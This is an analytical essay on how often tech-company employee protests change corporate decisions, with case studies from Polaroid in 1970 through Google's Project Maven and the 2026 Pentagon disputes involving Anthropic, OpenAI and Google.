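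The research that comes closest to measuring how often companies respond to protest is about outsiders, not employees. Stanford GSB (2015) described two working papers by Sarah Soule and her co-authors, one on more than 750 shareholder resolutions about the environment and the other on activists' dealings with 300 corporations. Companies responded more when activists protested more, but activists could not count on winning any particular dispute. Shareholders can vote and outside campaigners can embarrass a company, but neither group can withhold labor as employees can, so the finding applies only loosely to employee protests.

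Boag and colleagues borrow a prediction from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." In her examples, a vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because the employer could meet their demands cheaply, but hospital nurses who want a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio may have to strike. The best-documented cases in technology allow a rough test of the prediction.

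### Polaroid and South Africa

In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at the camera company Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams found a sample identity card made for a South African government department. South Africa's white government forced black people to carry passbooks, and Polaroid's instant cameras could supply the photographs. Hunter, Williams and others demanded that the company leave the country, denounce apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. They then called for a boycott, which Abdalla describes as the first anti-apartheid boycott of an American corporation.

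Leaving South Africa would have cost Polaroid very little, since the country provided well under 1% of its sales. The protesters had little leverage as employees, because Polaroid could replace them. But the company sold cameras to the American public and had a reputation as a progressive employer, so it had reason to fear bad publicity.

Polaroid sent a group of employees to South Africa to investigate. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment, in which it would stay in the country but stop selling to the government, press its local distributor to pay black workers better, and give money for black education. Williams had left the company by then, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter the following month.

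In November 1977 the Boston Globe reported that Polaroid's distributor had been secretly supplying the South African government despite the ban on such sales, and Polaroid ended the relationship and left the country. The protesters can fairly take credit for the 1971 promise, which Polaroid had shown no sign of making before they objected, but for only part of the withdrawal. A leak from the distributor exposed the sales, and the anti-apartheid movement had become far stronger since the police killings in Soweto in 1976. But the promise made the leak much more damaging, because a newspaper could show that Polaroid's products were going where the company had said they would not.

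### Google's walkout and its Chinese search engine

The Google walkout of November 2018 is probably the clearest success. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan trace the walkout to a New York Times report that Google had given Andy Rubin, a senior executive accused of sexual misconduct, a $90 million payout. Rubin denied the accusation. The organisers' demands included an end to forced arbitration, a public report on harassment, and an employee representative on the board.

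A week after 20,000 people walked out, Google ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment and assault claims. In February 2019 it extended the change to all disputes with its own employees. The concession exposed Google to more lawsuits but did not affect its products or customers. Google refused the protesters' demand for an employee board seat, which would have given staff a permanent say in other decisions.

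Microsoft and Uber had dropped forced arbitration for harassment claims before Google did, and the #MeToo movement had made the practice hard to defend. But given the size of the walkout and how quickly Google responded, the company probably would not have acted that week without the protest. Facebook and Airbnb made similar changes within days.

The change has also lasted. In 2022 Congress gave people with harassment and assault claims the right to refuse forced arbitration, so Google can no longer reimpose it for those claims. Google's new policy did less for many of the people who had walked out, because it did not bind the outside firms that employed temporary and contract workers. Those workers made up more than half of Google's workforce, according to the magazine Logic, and the organisers had included them in their demands. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker,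 accused Google of retaliating against them, which it denied. Both left in 2019.

It is less clear who stopped Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. After the news site The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and ethical review. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, resigned, and in November staff published a letter asking Google to cancel the project. Belfield quotes an email from two employees who called relying on protests against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

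Some staff could do more than sign letters. In December The Intercept reported that Google had cut off an important source of data for Dragonfly, searches made through a Chinese website Google owned, after members of its privacy team complained that colleagues had bypassed them. The reviewers didn't need to threaten to resign, because Google's procedures gave them grounds to insist on being consulted, and Dragonfly's managers had ignored those procedures.

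In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Abdalla treats the cancellation as a quick success for worker activism, but human rights groups had also campaigned against the project, and the US vice president, Mike Pence, had publicly told Google to end it. Google also lacked the Chinese government's permission to launch, so it may have given up a product it could never have released.

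If China had allowed Google to launch Dragonfly, dropping the project could have cost the company billions of dollars a year, more than any other employee victory in this record. Without that permission, Google lost mainly the engineering work it had already done. Staff probably deserve credit for exposing the project and slowing it down, but it is much more doubtful that they kept Google out of the Chinese market.

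### Microsoft's refusals

Microsoft employees tried similar methods in the same period and lost. In June 2018, more than 100 of them asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency responsible for deportations, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents. Microsoft kept the contract. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, condemned the separations but said the company's work for the agency involved routine services such as email and calendars.

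In October 2018 another group of Microsoft employees urged the company not to bid for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft bid anyway and won in 2019, but the government later cancelled the contract. In February 2019 employees demanded that Microsoft abandon a $479 million deal to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army, because they had not agreed to work on weapons. More than 200 eventually signed the demand. Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected to protect them.

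Microsoft also said that employees who objected to military work could ask for a different job within the company. The offer was considerate, but it weakened the protest. An engineer who moves to another team can keep her salary without doing work she objects to, so she is less likely to resign, and the company continues developing the Army's headset.

The risk to other government business explains these refusals better than the money at stake in each contract. Microsoft's annual revenue was above $100 billion, and it could easily have given up $19.4 million. But if it had dropped one agency at employees' request, every other part of the government would have had reason to think its contract might be next. Even a demand over a small contract can therefore be very expensive to grant, and staff who consider only that contract's value may underestimate how much pressure they need.

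In 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion for the headsets. Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025, after years of technical trouble in which soldiers complained of headaches and nausea. Staff opposition played little visible part in the handover.

### What Amazon promised on climate

In April 2019, Amazon employees publicly backed a shareholder resolution asking the board to report on how the company would reduce its use of fossil fuels. Boag and colleagues record that 70% of the votes went against it. The employees then planned a walkout for 20 September, demanding zero emissions by 2030, an end to cloud contracts that helped oil companies extract more oil, and no more money for politicians who denied climate change.

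The day before the walkout, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced the Climate Pledge, which committed the company to net-zero emissions by 2040. He also announced an order for 100,000 electric vans, but Amazon kept its oil and gas customers.

Boag and colleagues say that the employees' campaign led to the pledge. The date of the announcement supports them, since a company of Amazon's size does not design such a plan overnight but can choose when to announce it. Staff had less influence over the content. Investors were also pressing large companies on climate, and several of Amazon's rivals had already made commitments. Electric vans may also save a delivery company money in the long run. Amazon refused one demand, which would have lost it customers.

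Amazon's climate pledge for 2040 remains in force, but it is difficult to judge before then. The company's reported emissions rose from about 51 million tonnes in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024 as the business grew, and in 2023 it abandoned a separate target of making half its shipments carbon-neutral by 2030.

In April 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, leaders of the climate campaign and two of the people most likely to hold the company to its climate commitments, after they criticised conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. They said it was retaliating for their activism, and Tim Bray, a vice president, resigned in protest. Boag and colleagues report that the two women later settled with Amazon for an undisclosed sum. The settlement may make another employer hesitate to dismiss activists, but it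 came more than a year after the dismissals.

In June 2018, about 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to the police. Amazon kept selling it for two years. In June 2020, during the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition market, and the same week Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. In 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely.

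The staff letter alone clearly did not win Amazon's pause, but it was part of the wider pressure that did. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises research in which studies by nonprofit groups fuelled protest by workers and investors, and public anger in 2020 then led several competing companies to act at once. IBM's departure also reduced Amazon's risk of losing customers during a pause, because it left one less rival to take them. Boag and colleagues warn that, without a law, sellers could return once they stop fearing a backlash.

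### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By then, employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned for more than a year for Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. They had interrupted company events, and later that month some occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several protesters.

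In May, Microsoft had said that an internal review found no evidence that its technology had helped harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a new review, and on 25 September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

That sequence suggests that the press report mattered more than the protests. A year of petitions and disruption had not changed Microsoft's position, but seven weeks of scrutiny over a specific, documented use did. However, the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees probably had more effect by disclosing information than their colleagues had by protesting. The campaigners kept attention on the issue and made it awkward for Microsoft to ignore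 the report, but how much that added is guesswork.

Microsoft granted a small part of what the protesters wanted. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and it based the decision on its existing terms of service, which let it act without accepting that employees may choose its customers. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the first article, so the decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. Microsoft still went further than Google, which kept its Israeli cloud contract after dismissing about 50 people over protests against it.

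### Protests that nobody hears about

All these cases became famous, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often employees win. Suppose employees at a group of companies raise 100 objections in a year. Managers quietly accept 30 and reject 50 that go no further. The other 20 become public protests, and the companies give in to four. Employees have won 34% of the time, but a researcher working from newspapers would find four wins in 20 protests, or 20%. If people later remember all four wins but only four of the 16 losses, employees appear to win half the time.

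A count of public protests can understate or overstate what staff can achieve. It can be too low because managers find it easiest to settle objections early when they cost little to meet, which leaves the expensive ones to become public. It can be too high because a company that changes course makes a better story than one that carries on, so people are more likely to remember it. A protest may also still be counted as a success after its gains have been lost. Someone who stopped following Polaroid in 1971, for example, would have thought that it no longer supplied the South African government.

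The archive includes some small victories that hardly anyone cites. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya list a January 2022 protest by Facebook moderators, employed by the contractor Accenture, against an order to return to the office. Some threatened to resign, and Accenture withdrew the order. Tan mentions that YouTube workers got the company to remove anti-Asian content in 2021. Both demands were narrow, and neither required the employer to give up a customer or a product.

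A campaign can also look like a major victory because the company had nothing to lose by agreeing. In December 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States, an idea Donald Trump had suggested while running for president. Boag and colleagues count the pledge as a success because Facebook, Google and eight other companies then made similar commitments and the government never pursued the policy. But nobody had yet asked the companies to do this work. The pledge may have discouraged the government from asking, though it could have dropped the idea for many other reasons.

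The largest gap in the record is probably objections that people never pressed. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, 38% of employees in a 2019 survey by the public relations firm Weber Shandwick had spoken up about their employer's conduct on a controversial social issue. That figure includes employees who spoke up in support, and even a minor act could count as speaking up.

*It's about Power* (2023), a study of software engineers by David Widder and colleagues, draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses and surveillance. They often felt unable to resolve them because they could not risk losing their jobs or because their companies rewarded other things. The study shows that well-paid engineers with scarce skills can feel powerless even when companies are supposedly desperate to keep them. It cannot show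 how common the feeling is, because the sample was small and people who worry about ethics may be more likely to answer such a survey.

Engineers in that study thought that product managers, who decide what a team builds and in what order, had the power to act on ethical concerns. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, however, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers who worked with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. The managers said that they upheld standards set by senior leaders and did not make independent ethical decisions. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed, although this may be because companies that already behave well attract such leaders.

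Smith and colleagues found that product managers could take some precautions on their own authority, such as reviewing a product with their team or protecting users' data, but needed the organisation's backing to delay a product.

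## Google and Project Maven, 2018

People who believe that staff can change a technology company's decisions usually cite Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to find objects in military video. Google joined the programme in September 2017. After staff protests, it decided in June 2018 not to renew its contract.

### From the contract to the announcement

The Defense Department started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The software's first job was to detect vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories (Conger and Cameron, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*). But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven from day to day, and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects.

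Cukor wanted Google more than any other company. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that Cukor got no reply from DeepMind and made no headway with Google Brain, the company's other AI research group. He then tried Google Cloud, which rents out computing and was looking for customers. It joined Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company.

Google kept the deal quiet. *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (The Intercept, 2018) quotes emails showing that the Defense Department could not mention Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, expected the news to get out and suggested that Google announce the deal on its own terms, but Google never did.

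Google's involvement in Maven was secret until employees revealed it. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to Maven in an internal blog post, according to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute. By late February 2018 staff were discussing it on an internal mailing list, and some of them talked to Gizmodo, which published Conger and Cameron's article on 6 March. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Many staff were unconvinced because the military could use the reviewed images to choose where to send a missile.

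Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by early April. By 1 June, a Reuters source put the number above 4,600 (Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*, 2018), while other reports that weekend gave about 4,000. Even the highest count was about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

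More than 700 Google employees joined an internal online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some planned a public rally in San Francisco for July, to coincide with a Google conference. The Intercept reported that more than 700 academics signed their own protest letter.

About a dozen employees had resigned or were resigning by mid-May, and Reuters' source later counted at least 13. Some left over the ethics of drone warfare and others because they thought Google had been secretive. One told Gizmodo they had become less and less impressed with managers' response to people's concerns.

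On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told her division that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

### What Google gave up

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Black put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months, of a total of $25 million to $30 million. Either amount was trivial for Google, which had $110 billion in revenue in 2017 and took in $15 million in a little over an hour.

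Black expected much more spending as the programme grew, writing that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept read this as a forecast of Google's revenue, but the figure could at least as plausibly be the whole programme's budget. In that case, Google would have received $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept the same share as in the first contract.

Maven could also have helped Google win other military business. Black called it "directly related" to the Defense Department's move to cloud computing. The department planned a contract for that move, JEDI, which Microsoft's staff later opposed. Black also said the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

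| Business at stake | Possible value | Yearly value as a share of Google's 2017 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The existing Maven contract | $9m to $15m over 18 months | about 0.01% or less |
| Maven at its expected size | up to $250m a year | about 0.2% or less |
| JEDI | up to $10bn over ten years | about 0.9% |

The JEDI figure overstates what Google risked because the company might well have lost the bid anyway. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) described the bid as a long shot even before the protests, since rivals had more experience with the older systems that large agencies use. If Google had, for illustration, a 10% chance of winning, the bid was worth $1 billion in expected revenue over ten years. That is far more than the Maven contract was worth, but it averages $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of Google's annual revenue.

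Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the required security clearances, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Fortune (2018) reported that Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. The protest may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Google had good commercial reasons to drop a bid it would probably have lost.

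Leaving Maven cost Google more than the $9 million its executives talked about, but much less than the $10 billion that the JEDI contract might have brought. The company gave up a promising way into a new market when Amazon and Microsoft were well ahead of it in cloud computing. It didn't have to delay or withdraw any of the products that earned most of its money.

### Why Google gave way

Three people at the 1 June meeting told Gizmodo that Greene had given the backlash as a reason. According to the passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that it had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. She added that Google had taken the contract when it was seeking military work more aggressively. The account is second-hand, but companies rarely come this close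 to admitting that a protest changed their plans.

Greene was more guarded in public. In a statement Google published the following week, she acknowledged calls to cancel the contract but did not say they had influenced the decision. She described the work as "low-res object identification using AI" and said its main purpose was to save lives.

Staff protest and press coverage strengthened each other. Employees gave reporters information that Google had withheld, and the coverage alerted colleagues elsewhere in the company to a petition they might want to sign. Reporters then covered the new signatures and found more people willing to talk. Greene's $9 million figure became an embarrassment once journalists had Black's emails, which The Intercept reported on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement. Google was already drafting its principles, so it had probably been considering its exit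 before the article appeared, but the leak made it hard to keep calling Maven a minor experiment.

Executives also had reason to worry about recruitment. Employees had argued in their letter that the damage to Google's reputation could make it harder to attract talented people, according to Truthout. The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) reported that many of the company's top AI researchers worried the contract was a first step towards using AI to kill. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, was willing to sell the military services such as email but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. Google's leading researchers would have been much harder to replace than the 13 employees if they had also left. No leaked email shows executives weighing that risk, so its part in the decision is a reasonable inference.

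The protest also made the contract less valuable to keep. Bloomberg cited a senior defence official who had described the disagreement inside Google as "baggage" that made the company a less attractive partner. Google's sales staff valued Maven mainly for the contracts it might lead to, and those became less likely as the dispute went on. In terms of the earlier rule, employees raised the expected loss from refusing them and lowered C, the cost of giving them what they wanted. The reduction in C depends on a customer who cares whether the supplier's staff are willing, and most people who pay for a chatbot would never hear of a dispute among its developers.

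### The military work that continued

Google did not cancel the contract, although the signatories had asked it to. Greene wrote that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", and the company kept working on Maven until March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find another contractor.

It was unclear which other military contracts Google would refuse. Bloomberg saw a celebratory email to the signatories that quoted Greene as saying the company "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". The Intercept's sources said Google had not committed to giving up other military AI work. Both accounts could be accurate, because nobody had defined "similar".

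In 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work. According to an email obtained by The Intercept, that company would run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud computing, without Google's specialised AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. The signatories had written that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, as quoted in the Software Ethics Casebook. Selling computing power to the replacement contractor seems hard to reconcile with that standard.

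A few months later, The Intercept (2019) reported that Gradient Ventures, a Google fund for AI start-ups, had backed a company that helped the Army analyse battlefield drone data. Google employees said anonymously that this seemed to be another way around the company's promise to vet military uses of AI.

### What changed for the Pentagon

Google's departure looked serious at first. Harwell (2018), in *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*, called it a setback for the Pentagon's plans to use AI on battlefield data.

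Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data analysis company he had known since about 2009. He had hoped Google would build what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which AI would mark what it found in drone video and other intelligence. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. It competed with other companies and, over six months, built a pilot version of what became Maven Smart System.

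Manson reports that every branch of the US military now uses that system, which combines the work of more than 50 companies. Amazon and Microsoft also supply Maven. An official told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that large language models had then raised it to 5,000. These figures are for capacity and come from an agency with an interest in the technology's success.

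Google's exit may have delayed Maven. In an early trial in Somalia, the software's labels flickered on and off so much that analysts soon stopped using it, and Manson says the technology remained unreliable for years. Google's engineers might have fixed these faults sooner. But some of the trouble came from old military computer systems that no contractor could quickly replace, so the length of any delay can only be guessed.

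Maven also became harder for outsiders to examine. According to Lawfare, the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests since shortly after the 2018 controversy. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the publicity made officials more secretive.

Manson told Hendrix that the protesters' concerns were well-founded, because the Maven team was already trying to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles. Employees who did not want to help build such weapons got most of what they wanted, but those who hoped to keep AI out of targeting altogether failed, because other companies were willing to do the work. Safety researchers who ask to delay a dangerous model are usually in the same position as the second group, since the danger to the public is much the same whichever company releases it.

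### The AI Principles

The protest's most lasting result was a set of AI principles that Google published on 7 June 2018. The company might have written similar principles anyway. It had told Gizmodo in March that it was developing policies on military uses of machine learning, and Greene later said it had seen the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract. But it took the contract without them and published them only after three months of protest, so employees probably deserve much of the credit for the promise on weapons.

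The document sets out seven aims, including that AI should be socially beneficial, tested for safety and accountable to people. It then lists applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them. Google also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

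These principles probably would not have ruled out Maven. The principal purpose of software that labels trucks in drone video is arguably to sort images, even if an officer later uses the label to aim a missile. Greene wrote that Google would finish its Maven work in a way consistent with the principles, so the company evidently thought the two were compatible. The limit on surveillance was also loose, because governments disagree about which norms they accept. Kelleher (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* on the day the principles were published.

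Google also kept the right to interpret its own promise. Staff had seen this problem coming and, in the email celebrating Greene's announcement, urged colleagues to make sure they were not "cut out of the process" of governing the principles. The published text gave employees no part in that process. Internal reviewers applied the principles, and in 2019 they approved the contractor that took over Maven.

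Google's AI principles gave employees a written reason to object to a contract, and the company cited them when it left the JEDI competition. The promise on weapons lasted nearly seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025.

By 2026 it was harder for Google employees to organise. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, as saying that the company responded to the protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She may know of some of these changes only through former colleagues, since she had left. If she is right, Google removed the kind of channel through which staff had first learned about Maven. That year, some employees did not know that colleagues were circulating a letter against a new Pentagon contract.

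## Military contracts at Google and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to leave Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more in the following days. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, put the total at about 50. Google did not confirm that figure.

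Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its offices. Some of the fired workers said many of those fired had never entered the occupied offices. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces employees' right to act together, and no outcome is publicly known. A sit-in is more disruptive than the 2018 petition against Project Maven, so the firings don't show that Google would have punished people for signing a letter.

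Nimbus was also harder to leave than Maven, where Google only had to let an 18-month contract run out. The Intercept reported that a Google lawyer warned before the bid that Israel would insist on "a non negotiable contract". An investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian found that the deal forbids Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products. If that is right, Google could not have used its ordinary terms of service to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit, as Microsoft did in 2025.

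Some of Google's AI researchers also objected to its military work, but Google kept its contracts with military organisations. According to TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024), nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter that year asking Google to drop them.

### The end of the weapons promise

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the deal included a promise that the military and intelligence agencies would never use DeepMind's technology, according to the newsletter Transformer. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Google's AI Principles of the same year ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that omitted both prohibitions.

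The post argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on it. In a later interview Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to stop Google from signing a new Pentagon contract. His essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), quotes the interview at length and is the most detailed account of the dispute from inside the company.

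Hassabis also said that nothing had changed about Google's principles, because the basic test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replies that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Under the old principles, an employee could object to a weapons contract without knowing what it was worth. Under the new ones, she has to show that its harms outweigh its benefits, and her managers usually know much more about the benefits than she does.

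### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In January 2026 the Defense Department gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic's existing $200 million contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to drop those limits.

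According to Turner, Hegseth threatened that he would otherwise cancel the contract and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation normally used for compromised foreign firms, which would force military contractors to stop using Claude. He also threatened to obtain Claude anyway by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

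Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. Hegseth first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in their civilian work, which endangered much of Anthropic's business, but he later dropped the claim. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

The two sides disagreed about whether existing law was a sufficient limit, as the Pentagon thought. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. A promise to stay within the law would therefore still allow mass surveillance, one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused.

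### The letter from two companies' staff

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for the same two purposes, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

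On the day of the deadline, Lee (2026) counted 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI. A day later there were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total later reached nearly 1,000. The organisers verified where people worked but let them keep their names private, which probably helped the letter grow quickly. The 573 Google signatories were only about 0.3% of the company's roughly 187,000 employees. The 93 at OpenAI were about 2% of its staff, if it still had the roughly 4,000 employees it had the year before.

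The letter accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," it said, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. If Google executives were sure that OpenAI would refuse the Pentagon, they would have less reason to fear losing business or political favour by refusing too.

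But that executive needed to know what OpenAI's leaders would do, and a list of OpenAI employees was weak evidence of that. Even the leaders' statements proved unreliable. OpenAI had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI, whose staff were not part of the letter, accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

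Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that workers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon published a separate statement in which they addressed the Pentagon dispute and also demanded openness about contracts with immigration agencies. Broader demands can attract more supporters, but each company would have to give up more to meet them.

### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

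OpenAI's agreement allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, with some limits that OpenAI published. The first version ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. It also barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon remained free to change that policy.

Many of OpenAI's employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that he said looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March he announced revised wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from companies. This addressed the gap in the law that had worried the experts. The published limit on weapons did not change.

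Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but thought OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining the limits. Her resignation can't have caused the contract revision, which came five days earlier, and OpenAI made no comparable change to the contract in response to her leaving.

Staff probably helped bring about the new surveillance clause, but customers and outside lawyers were complaining in the same few days. OpenAI gave up little, since it kept the contract and the Pentagon accepted the wording. The clause may still be worth having. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it. Because the work is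 classified, outsiders are unlikely to find out whether the Pentagon keeps to the limit.

### How Google came to sign

Turner did not think a petition would stop Google, and he thought the company could cope if 100 ordinary research engineers left. In his view, only a handful of stars mattered, and perhaps only Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its work on the Gemini models. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he could not stay if the company accepted the Pentagon's terms.

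About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal. The Decoder, citing an early New York Times report, had put the number at more than 100. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Dean was the only senior Google executive to take a public position.

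Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer instead. It would bar the company's AI from systems that select and attack targets unless a human had appropriate control over each attack. Customers also could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. Google could still sell AI for missile defence and logistics. A review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for the cloud division, would advise on contracts and could cause delays of no more than ten days.

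Dean did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation. Turner's account is one-sided and withholds most private conversations, so readers can't tell what Dean or Hassabis said to Pichai. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign because the final contract contained no binding limits. That is plausible, but Pichai could also have heard such a threat and decided to take the risk.

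Dean left Google in August to start a company with colleagues. He said Pichai had tried in several meetings to persuade them to stay, and he did not link his departure to the Pentagon. The meetings suggest that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. If Dean made no threat in March, his value to the company gave the campaign no leverage.

The campaign did make Google look less dependable to the Pentagon. In March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had abandoned Maven in 2018, and that the researchers' support for Anthropic's lawsuit had added to the officials' worry that Google might back out again. This could help explain why Google signed two months after OpenAI, though negotiations over classified work can be slow for many reasons.

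In late April, with a deal close, employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified military work. When ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported on the letter, more than 560 people had signed, including more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The total later reached about 1,000. The employees argued that Google would have no way of noticing if the military used Gemini for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because classified networks are cut off from the internet. They were asking for much more than Turner had, because refusing would have shut Google out of a whole market.

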